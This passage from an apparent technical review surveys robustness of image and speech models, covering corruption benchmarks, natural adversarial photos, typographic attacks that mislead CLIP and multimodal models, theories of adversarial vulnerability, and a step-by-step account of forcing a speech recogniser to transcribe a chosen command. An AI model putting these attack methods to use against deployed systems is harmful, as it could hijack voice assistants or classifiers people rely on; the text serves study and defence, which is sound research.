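Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to measure failures that happen by chance. It contains ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, including camera noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. Because fog hides more than a change of brightness does, they divide a network's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, the 2012 classifier:

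corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

where E and A are the two networks' error rates at each strength. The average over all 15 corruptions, as a percentage, is the network's score. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7. That was less progress than it seems. On clean pictures ResNet-50 made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet, so corruption had eaten up much of its lead. Measured by how much accuracy a network loses, robustness had, if anything, declined.

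Scores have improved a great deal since. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C error of 19.6 for its new model, the successor to DINOv2. But in *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues doubt that such scores still measure how models handle unfamiliar images, because web-collected training sets already contain plenty of blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. They devised six distortions that are rare even in those training sets. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with unrelated image patches.

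A large model with web-scale training labelled 99.8% of undistorted pictures correctly in a simplified test with 16 categories. Its accuracy fell to 45.2% on the mosaics, 51.2% on the pictures in vertical lines and 24.6% on those under patches. Most of the information was still there, since the same model reached 80.6%, 93.6% and 67.4% respectively after training on the distortions.

These distortions are hard for people too. Nineteen students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then picked a category. The best student and the best model did about equally well on three distortions, and the model did far better on the other three. People and models tended to get different pictures wrong. The agreement between their errors ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means identical errors.

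Models that answer questions about pictures also tolerate ordinary corruption fairly well. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), one such model answered 59.3% of questions correctly under the mildest of three levels of blur and 55.3% under the strongest. Its accuracy varied by at most about 2.5 points across the levels of noise and JPEG compression, and it did not fall steadily as the corruption got stronger.

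### Photographs that nobody altered

An attacker can also search through real photographs instead of perturbations. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran them through two ResNet-50 networks. They threw out any picture that either network got right on any of ten crops, or for which either gave the right label more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same confusion could occur and chose clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, the number of pictures fell from 81,413 to 8,925, then to 1,452 and finally to 80.

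The resulting collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs in 200 categories. A newly trained ResNet-50 labelled 2.17% of them correctly, while the researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%. ResNet-50's low score follows from how they chose the pictures, but that selection didn't guarantee that networks of other designs would also fail. DenseNet-121 got about 2% right, and a small vision Transformer 19%. Nobody altered these pictures, so they aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense, but they transfer between networks in much the same way.

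Simple remedies did little at the time. Pretraining on about ten times as much labelled data raised ResNet-50's score to only 11.4%. Training on four fifths of ImageNet-A did not clearly improve results on the remaining fifth, so the errors do not seem to share one cause that a network could unlearn.

Many of the failures involved the surroundings. Networks linked hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. As an alligator swam through a series of video frames, the predicted label switched among classes such as cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. ObjectNet tests such weaknesses more systematically. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), its creators had people photograph objects while controlling the background, rotation and viewpoint.

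The table compares ResNet-50 with four newer models. The newer models' results come from the paper *DINOv3* and were measured with a simple classifier trained on top of each model. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, while SigLIP 2 and the model from *Perception Encoder* (2025) also learned from accompanying text.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | ImageNet-A accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy |
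|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.7 | 2.2% | not reported |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 | 81.7% | 66.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 | 84.6% | 78.6% |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 22.7 | 89.0% | 80.2% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 | 86.9% | 79.0% |

The best of these models scores about as well on ImageNet-A as people are estimated to. Larger training sets explain part of the improvement, but the models are also much bigger than ResNet-50. Unusual backgrounds and poses still cause errors. The four newer models score between 9 and 21 points lower on ObjectNet than on ordinary ImageNet pictures, although the two tests do not cover the same categories.

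ImageNet-A also targets the weak spots of one old network, and searches against current models find different ones. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 questions on tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) reported that models were consistently weak on 2,876 questions that are easy for people, including counting and visual tracking. Models have become much more reliable at naming the main object in a photograph than at these other visual tasks.

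### Texture against shape

One explanation for such failures is that networks recognise surfaces instead of objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. ResNet-50 labelled a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant", with 63.9% confidence. People and networks chose among 16 categories, and the measure was

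shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Answers that matched neither cue did not count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 42.9% for AlexNet. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. Its shape bias rose to 81%, and it coped better with nearly every distortion they tried, though not blur. However, Hendrycks and colleagues found that the same kind of training raised accuracy on the natural photographs in ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points.

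Later work suggests that the test exaggerates the difference between people and networks. In the original pictures, the texture fills the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture grew with the amount of textured background. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the textures retain colours and pieces of outline, and that people answered by clicking on icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also shows that the supposed textures contain traces of outlines. A figure like 22% therefore partly reflects how Geirhos and colleagues made the pictures.

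*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision encoders still relied mostly on texture in tests of this kind, and that using language in training moved them clearly towards shape. This helps explain why captions might make a vision model more robust, but captions have also introduced a weakness that older classifiers lacked.

### Written words

CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, also learned to recognize written words, so text placed in an image can change how CLIP classifies it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) found that some of CLIP's individual units, or neurons, respond both to a thing and to its name. One neuron responds to piggy banks and also to the characters "$$$". When the researchers put dollar signs over a picture of a poodle, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. In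 the same paper, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2% when the word "iPod" was written eight times over a picture of a meerkat. CLIP also classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label as an iPod. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* notes that such typographic attacks need only pen and paper.

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, tested this on a larger scale with 1,162 photographs, each showing an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. Models had to choose between the object and the word. As a control, the researchers painted over the word in each photograph. Across 99 models that match pictures with text, the words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. One of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The test somewhat favours the attack, because models cannot give an answer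 that includes both the object and the word, such as "a clock beside a note that reads taxi".

More training data did not reliably help. One CLIP-style model scored between 68.4% and 91.8% depending on its training data. It scored 80.1% when trained on a smaller version of the DataComp collection and 68.4% when trained on the larger version.

A large language model behind the vision encoder did help. Three LLaVA models that use the same vulnerable CLIP encoder scored 58.4%, 58.0% and 84.9%, and the one with by far the largest language model scored highest. The notes lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score by 8.2 points and GPT-4o's by only 2.7. The weakness still matters where CLIP is used without a large language model. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) examines it in household robots, which might pick up the wrong object because of a label.

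### Patterns that mean nothing to people

A classifier can also be confident when there is nothing to recognise. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started with no real object and searched for pictures to which a network would give a chosen label with high confidence. They used gradients, and also evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary pictures and keep the most successful. One of the resulting pictures looks like television static to people, but the network labelled it as a lion with 99.99% confidence.

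This can happen because a classifier has no way to answer "none of these". It also happens with real photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 2,000 pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 labels that ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence. They checked whether a network's confidence could separate these pictures from ordinary ones. ResNet-50 scored 16.2% on their measure, where chance is about 16.7%, and pretraining on more data raised this only to 21.9%.

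The high scores of recent models on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C don't measure this weakness, because every image in those tests shows something from the list of classes the model can choose from. A model that answers in sentences isn't limited to such a list, so it can at least describe an image of static correctly.

### Better on average, still weak in the worst case

Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on randomly rotated and shifted pictures. This raised its ImageNet accuracy after a random change from 63.4% to 68.6%, but its accuracy under the full search for the worst change rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Training on the worst of ten random changes raised the worst-case accuracy to 52.8%.

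Progress on one kind of worst case may not carry over to another. On images of handwritten digits, a network trained to resist pixel attacks did far worse against rotations and shifts than an ordinary one. Under the full search, its accuracy was 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network. On ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues measured 1.68% accuracy for a ResNet-50 with this kind of training, slightly less than for the ordinary version. Conversely, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence that attackers had already broken still made a network much steadier under common, random changes.

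Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors in random noise and adversarial examples have the same underlying cause, and that progress on both should go together. A simplified case shows how they can be right about the cause even if a large improvement on random noise brings only a small one against attacks. Suppose the boundary between "snail" and "mitten" is flat, and we add random noise of strength σ to every value of a snail picture. If 1% of the noisy copies cross the boundary, the boundary lies 2.33σ from the original picture. The noise itself has a total length of about 388σ in a picture with 150,528 values, because the length grows with the square root of their number. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary therefore needs a change about 167 times smaller than the noise. If better training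 cuts the random errors tenfold, to 0.1%, the boundary moves only to 3.09σ, so the attacker needs a change about a third larger than before.

Current multimodal models show a similar split. Handwritten notes hardly affected GPT-4o, but the tailored pixel changes described earlier misled it in up to 95% of cases. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that such changes lowered accuracy on questions about pictures by up to 36 points for LLaVA and about 10 for Llama 3.2 Vision. It also reports that standard benchmark scores did not predict which model would lose less accuracy.

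The distinction also affects any comparison with speech. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted in 2019 that speech researchers paid more attention to street noise, background chatter and wind than to adversarial sound, because these common noises were everywhere and still unsolved. A recogniser that works well on a noisy street has passed an average-case test, which is little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker.

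## Why are image classifiers so sensitive?

Image classifiers often withstand heavy random noise, but much smaller changes designed by an attacker can fool them. Researchers don't agree on why. The proposed causes are the number of inputs, the training images, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and the way networks store what they learn, and several of these could be right at once. Some should weaken speech recognisers just as much, because a recording is also a long list of numbers. If vision is the easier target, the explanation must be a cause that affects images more than recordings.

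### Many small changes add up

Early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues the opposite, that networks are too linear. The simplest classifier computes a score as a weighted sum of its n inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If an attacker may change each input by at most ε, the fast gradient sign method moves every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by

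ε · m · n,

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring signs.

In a picture with 150,528 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, suppose each input changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. If the average weight size is 0.01 and every change pushes the score in the same direction, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In a classifier with two labels, that is enough to lower the probability of "snail" from 95% to 5%. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.015 (for weights of equal size). Nobody could see either change, but the first shifts the score 388 times as much, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs.

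Deep networks are not weighted sums, but engineers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. The fast gradient sign method treats the loss as linear, and Goodfellow and colleagues took its success as evidence that this near-linearity makes networks vulnerable. Their training experiments also fit this explanation. On handwritten digits, adding random noise to every pixel during training only reduced the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 86.2%. Random noise almost never lines up with the weights, so training with it rarely exposes the network to the changes that cause errors.

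*High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that the original score is a sum over the same n inputs, so it may grow with n as well. The picture would then lie further from the boundary between labels, and a fixed ε might no longer be enough to cross it. Whether this happens depends on how the weights change as n grows.

### Larger inputs, steeper gradients

Engineers normally start training from random weights, scaled so that a unit's output has the same typical size however many inputs it receives. With d inputs, a typical weight is then about 1/√d. As d grows, the original score stays roughly the same size, while an aligned attack shifts it by ε · d/√d, or ε√d. This answers the objection for untrained networks. It also corrects the 2014 argument, in which the shift grew in proportion to d.

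*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proved that this square-root growth holds for a wide class of networks, almost regardless of how their layers are arranged. The proof applies only before training and excludes residual networks such as ResNet-50. To see what happens after training, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained similar networks with equal numbers of weights at each size. Accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed the same, but the networks became easier to fool as the pictures grew. The sum of the gradients' absolute values grew with √d, as predicted.

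Copying pixels adds no information. A network that averaged the copies would have been exactly as hard to fool as one that worked on the small pictures, so the extra weakness came from what the networks learned to do with the extra inputs. Adversarial training (training on adversarial examples made against the network) reduced this weakness and eventually removed it, but made the networks somewhat less accurate. On real high-resolution photographs in 12 classes, adversarially trained networks achieved a better balance of accuracy and robustness with the full pictures than with shrunken ones. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also compares networks across resolutions. On two of its image collections, the most robust network at every size was adversarially trained.

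Input size explains little of the difference between image classifiers and speech recognizers. A five-second recording has 80,000 inputs. By the square-root rule, a classifier of pictures with 150,528 inputs should be only about 1.4 times as sensitive to the same relative change as a recognizer is on that recording, and on any recording longer than 9.4 seconds the recognizer should be the more sensitive of the two. CIFAR-10 classifiers are also easy to fool, though each picture has 3,072 inputs, about as many as a fifth of a second of sound.

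The number of inputs can also overstate how many ways an attacker has to change the result. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) confines attacks on ImageNet pictures to a smaller subspace, which separates the size of the input from the number of directions in which an attacker may change it. In a speech recogniser with a fixed front end such as MFCC, some changes to the waveform never reach the network, so the attacker has fewer than 80,000 useful directions. How much this protects the recogniser depends on which directions the front end removes.

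### Predictive patterns that people do not see

A network may react to invisible changes because it has learned useful patterns that people don't notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that photographs contain faint patterns that really do predict the label. Training rewards accuracy, so a network will use these patterns as readily as ears or tails.

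They define a feature f as any number computed from the picture. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E denotes the average over pictures. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It helps on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse it.

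Their main experiment tests whether a network can learn from such features alone:

1. Pick a new label t for each training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule that maps each old label to a new one.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary classifier answer t.
3. Store the altered picture with the label t. To a person, it looks like the original picture with the wrong label.
4. Train a new network on these pictures only, and test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

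The table shows the accuracy in the final test. "Restricted ImageNet" is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks scored far above the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10, although every training picture looked mislabelled. The perturbations must therefore have carried information that is also present in ordinary photographs. In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with considerable resistance to attack, so the choice of training data can matter as much as the training method.

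Some of the 63.3% may have another source, because Gabriel Goh found that visible features had kept a slight link to the random labels, which a network could use to gain a little accuracy. This criticism does not apply to the fixed-rule result, where the visible features pointed to the wrong label and could only lower the score. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network learns nothing useful, which means that some attacks exploit weaknesses other than useful non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that such features are enough to keep a network vulnerable unless training discourages their use. Those features alone cannot explain the enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures either, since copying pixels creates no new patterns.

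This may make vision weaker than speech, depending on how many faint but predictive patterns recordings contain. Ilyas and colleagues studied only images, but repeating their relabelling experiment on spoken words would test this directly. If the explanation is right, a speech recognizer's front end should also affect how fragile it is. MFCC discards fine detail before any learning begins, whereas wav2vec 2.0 learns from the raw waveform and could use any predictive detail in it.

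### Errors close to every picture

Geometry might make adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier that makes mistakes. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which a network must distinguish points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on a larger sphere around it. They proved a bound, which holds for any model, relating the error rate to the average distance between a point and the nearest error.

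A globe helps to show where such a bound comes from. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the globe's surface wrong, and all the errors form one round cap at the North Pole, the arrangement that keeps them furthest from everything else. The cap reaches 11.5 degrees from the pole, so every error is more than 78 degrees from the equator. On a sphere in 150,528 dimensions, almost the whole surface lies very close to the equator. A point's height above or below the equator is typically only 1/√150,528 of the radius, or 0.0026. A cap covering 1% of this sphere begins at 2.33 times that height, which is only about a third of a degree from the equator.

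For the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained on their spheres, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for a network's error rate, so it could be much larger only if the network made fewer errors. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends this kind of argument to data that are spread over the whole input space and not too concentrated anywhere.

Photographs, by contrast, fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that this concentration becomes stronger as resolution rises, so higher resolution should make classification easier. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) adds that the real pictures of a class may be a small fraction of everything the network assigns to that class. If they sit in the middle of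 that region, it does not matter that most of the region lies near its edge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the sphere result as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

A related argument starts from the fact that photographs fill very little of the space of possible images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) point out in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that low-dimensional data in a high-dimensional space have many directions leading away from them. A network can learn a boundary that separates the training pictures well but still puts points right next to them on the wrong side.

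Measurements are consistent with this explanation. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates how many directions the pictures of one CIFAR-10 class vary in, and compares this with the variation among all inputs that a network assigns to that class. By one measure, the real pictures varied in about ten directions, while the inputs assigned to the class varied in vastly more. The network was 94.78% accurate on ordinary pictures and 0% accurate under attack.

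*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) reports that removing surplus directions with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most, has not made networks more robust in practice. Surplus directions therefore seem to be only part of the problem. The paper suggests that classes overlap in the main directions, which forces a classifier to rely on directions in which the data vary little, and that training usually stops before the network has learned to use these properly.

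Speech looks no safer than vision from this point of view. The sphere bound depends on the square root of the number of inputs, so it again gives a factor of only about 1.4. Recorded speech also fills a tiny part of the space of possible waveforms, and training on speech alone does little to make a recogniser behave sensibly on anything else.

### Too few training examples

In a simple mathematical model of data, a classifier can need far more examples to resist attacks than to label ordinary inputs correctly. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that this gap exists for every training algorithm and every type of model. They found a similar gap in experiments with popular image collections.

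A linear classifier shows how such a gap can arise. If it estimates each weight from N pictures, each weight has an error of about 1/√N. On a new picture, these errors mostly cancel because their signs are more or less random relative to the pixel values. An attacker can choose a perturbation that makes them all add up, so each weight has to be much more accurate for the total error to be harmless. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw a similar pattern in adversarially trained networks, whose gradients were small on the training pictures but much larger on new ones. They suggest that a different network design might help instead of more data.

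The extra examples do not all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's errors under attack into two parts: wrong answers on the original picture, and answers that change when the picture is altered slightly. Only the first part requires labels to measure. Using unlabelled pictures to reduce the second part in training improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

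More training data doesn't always help adversarially trained classifiers. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proved for two simple models that additional examples can widen the gap between adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers before narrowing it. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that more data could raise or lower the accuracy of adversarially trained models. Both papers measured accuracy on unaltered inputs, so their results weaken the claim that more data solves everything but don't contradict the claim that robustness requires more data.

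The proof by Schmidt and colleagues cannot predict a difference between vision and speech because it does not establish how many examples each task requires. A large amount of ordinary training data is not enough to make a model robust. Whisper had plenty of it but was not trained to resist adversarial perturbations, and the weak ones used by Olivier and Raj still caused many errors.

### More features than directions

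Recent work looks for the cause inside the network. A layer with d units can represent d features without any overlap by giving each its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Networks often represent many more features than that, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. The directions then have to overlap. If vⱼ is the direction of feature j and aⱼ is how strongly the feature is active, the network reads

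aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i.

The second term, interference, stays small on ordinary pictures because most features are inactive. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, in a combination that no photograph would produce. If 200 features each overlap with "toaster" by 0.05, activating each by 0.1 raises the reading for "toaster" by 1, as though a toaster were fully present.

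Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active, since rarer features lead to more superposition. Vulnerability mostly rose as superposition increased. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition, and ordinary networks had about twice as much interference as adversarially trained ones.

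Gorton and Lewis then examined ResNet-18 classifiers with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features. The autoencoders did this more accurately for adversarially trained classifiers, which suggests less superposition. In the last stage of an ordinary classifier, unaltered pictures activated about 126 features on average, and pictures altered by projected gradient descent activated about 351. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that these measurements are indirect. They had no way to reduce superposition in a real classifier and see whether that made it harder to fool.

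In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the feature directions of small linear networks to calculate which perturbation should do the most damage, then compared it with the one found by projected gradient descent. The two had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated. When the network had a separate direction for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks transferred to a second network 5% of the time when the two networks had arranged their features differently, and 98% of the time when their training data had forced nearly the same arrangement on both.

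Superposition explains real image classifiers less well. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 and narrowed the layer before the final scores. Overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on other labels with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two directions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are at least that wide and still easy to fool, so attacks on them must mostly exploit something else, or interference in earlier layers, which this test did not cover. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not necessary for it.

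Their account reinterprets some of the older explanations. In their view, near-linearity makes attacks easy to find, while the overlaps determine which directions do damage. The same visual pattern could be robust in one network and non-robust in another, depending on how each stores it. Gorton and Lewis similarly suggest that the new networks in the relabelling experiment learned something from the perturbations because the perturbations were mixtures of features that are useful on ordinary pictures.

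If superposition in the last layer makes models fragile, some speech recognisers should be more fragile than others. ResNet-18 has to fit 1,000 ImageNet labels into 512 dimensions, so some of them must overlap. DeepSpeech chooses among fewer than 30 symbols in each frame, and its last layer has room to keep them all separate. Whisper chooses among roughly 50,000 tokens, so they must overlap as they do in a language model. Superposition could therefore help explain why an image classifier is less robust than an older speech recogniser such as DeepSpeech, but it gives no reason to expect Whisper to be more robust than an image classifier.

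### How much output the attacker must force

An image classifier takes in a lot of information and outputs very little. In *Trust but Verify*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2019) derive fragility from this compression, using voice recognition as one of their examples. Suppose a classifier has N inputs but bases its decision on only M numbers computed from them. They prove that, when perturbations are very small, the most damaging one moves those M numbers at least √(N/M) times as far as a random one of equal size does on average.

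For ResNet-18, with 150,528 inputs and 512 numbers before the final scores, the factor is at least 17. For five seconds of speech in DeepSpeech, with 7,000 numbers (250 frames with 28 symbols each), the factor is at least 3.4. The comparison favours speech only tentatively, because both figures are lower limits and an attacker who wants to change a single word can ignore most of the 7,000 numbers.

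Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much input an attacker must control to force a given amount of output. Fort used language models because the experimenter can vary both quantities. A language model turns every token of text into a list of d numbers, its activations. Fort altered the activations of the first few tokens until the model continued the text with a chosen sequence of random tokens. The longest sequence that worked half the time grew in proportion to the number of tokens under attack:

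t = κ · a,

where a is the number of altered tokens, t the number of forced ones and κ a constant for each model. In a version of the open model Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, the activations of one token could dictate about 128 others.

To compare models, Fort converted this into bits of input per bit of output:

χ = d · p / (κ · log₂ V),

where p is the number of bits per activation and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For the Pythia model just mentioned, this gives 2,048 × 16 / (128.4 × 15.6), or about 16. Five Pythia models of very different sizes all fell between 15 and 25, but Microsoft's Phi-1 needed 49, so the ratio is not universal. Replacing whole tokens instead of altering activations was far less effective per token, because a token carries so few bits. Per bit, the two attacks were within a factor of two of each other in the model where Fort compared them.

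Later work on compressing text supports the idea of a fixed capacity. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) adjusted a single input vector until a language model reproduced a whole passage from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for up to 1,568 tokens of ordinary prose but only 792 tokens of random words. The limit depended on how unpredictable the text was, and hardly at all on its length. An attacker should therefore find it easier to make a model produce a likely sentence than an unlikely one.

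Neither experiment limited how far the numbers could move, whereas an adversarial picture or recording has to stay close to the original. The ratio indicates whether an attacker has enough freedom to force an output, but it does not directly measure whether a person would notice the change. Both experiments also used language models, so applying their results to pictures and sound is an extrapolation.

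With that caution, Fort's argument predicts a difference between images and speech. Choosing one of 1,000 labels takes about 10 bits, so an attacker on ImageNet has some 15,000 inputs per bit of output. The sentence "okay google browse to evil dot com" has 34 characters, each a letter or a space, so specifying it takes at most about 160 bits. An attacker with five seconds of sound has some 500 samples per bit. That is a thirtieth of the ratio for the picture, but still far more than the one to three activations per bit that sufficed in Fort's models. Most of the difference comes from the task, because if the recogniser only had to pick one of 1,000 fixed commands, the attacker would have 8,000 samples per bit, about half as many as with the picture.

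## How is a speech recogniser made to hear something else?

Five seconds of sound contain 80,000 numbers that an attacker can adjust. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that this is enough to make a speech recogniser output a whole sentence of the attacker's choice, at least when the attacker has the recogniser's weights. Later attacks made the change harder to hear, reused one sound for many recordings and worked on Whisper. Two other methods don't need the weights. One removes faint parts of the speech, and the other sends commands to the microphone as ultrasound.

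### Forcing a chosen sentence

Carlini and Wagner look for the quietest perturbation δ that makes DeepSpeech write a target sentence t. The transcript itself is a poor guide for the search, because most small changes to the sound leave it exactly as it was. The CTC loss, which measures how improbable the network finds a whole text, changes smoothly and therefore has a usable gradient. The attack solves

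minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t), provided that no sample of δ exceeds a limit τ,

where c weighs reaching the target against staying close to the original. It proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the target sentence and set a loose limit τ.
2. Compute the gradient for every sample of the recording at once, back through the network and the MFCC steps, and adjust δ. Repeat until DeepSpeech writes exactly the target sentence.
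3. Lower τ and continue from the perturbation found so far.
4. Stop when no perturbation within the limit works any more, and keep the last one that did.

They tried this on 100 recordings with ten wrong sentences each, and it succeeded every time. The average distortion was −31 decibels, which means the perturbation's peak amplitude was about 1/35 of the recording's. In 95% of cases the distortion was between −15 and −45 decibels, or roughly 1/6 to 1/180. One example took about an hour to generate on a single graphics card, but generating ten at once averaged a few minutes each.

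Minimising the CTC loss makes the perturbation larger than it needs to be. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", minimising the loss still makes the first three letters more distinct, although only the last one needs to change. A second version of the attack starts from the result of the first and uses its alignment of symbols to frames. It penalises a frame only while another symbol scores higher than the target symbol, much like the score gap in the Carlini–Wagner attack on images. Each symbol also gets its own weight c, because some are harder to produce than others. These changes lowered the average distortion to −38 decibels, but the examples were guaranteed to work only with greedy decoding. With beam search, the transcript often came close to the target without matching it.

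How loud the perturbation must be depends on what the attacker wants:

| Goal | Distortion |
|---|---|
| Make DeepSpeech write nothing | below −45 dB |
| Replace one sentence with another | −31 dB on average |
| Make classical music come out as a sentence | −20 dB on average |
| Produce 50 characters a second, one for every frame | −18 dB on average |

Silencing speech is the easiest change to make, which partly explains why long recordings are easier to attack than short ones. The attacker can suppress the sounds in a long recording that don't fit the target phrase and keep those that do, but has to create new letters when the recording is short.

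A single gradient step, as in the fast gradient sign method, did not make speech recognisers output a sentence chosen by the attacker, though it did work when any wrong transcript would do. Carlini and Wagner took the failure as a sign that speech recognisers behave less linearly than image classifiers, because of the MFCC calculation and the many rounds of recurrent processing. But in their own earlier tests on the image classifier Inception v3, a single step had produced the chosen label for only 2% of photographs, so much of the difference may depend on whether the attacker needs a particular output or just a wrong one.

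The examples also failed when random noise was added, even noise too weak to change the transcription of ordinary recordings. Carlini and Wagner could build examples that survived such noise or MP3 compression, but the perturbations had to be about 10 and 15 decibels louder, respectively. None of the examples worked when played through a loudspeaker to a microphone.

### Hiding the change under louder sounds

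Limiting the size of each sample does not match what people hear. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. Qin and colleagues use it to decide where a perturbation can go. They cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (about an eighth of a second) and measure the power at each frequency. They then pick out the local peaks, estimate how far each one drowns out its neighbours, and combine the estimates into a threshold θ(k) for every frequency k. Anything below the threshold should be inaudible. The penalty for audible noise in a window is

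the average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0),

where p(k) is the perturbation's power in decibels. If the threshold at some frequency is 40 decibels, a perturbation of 38 costs nothing there and one of 45 costs 5.

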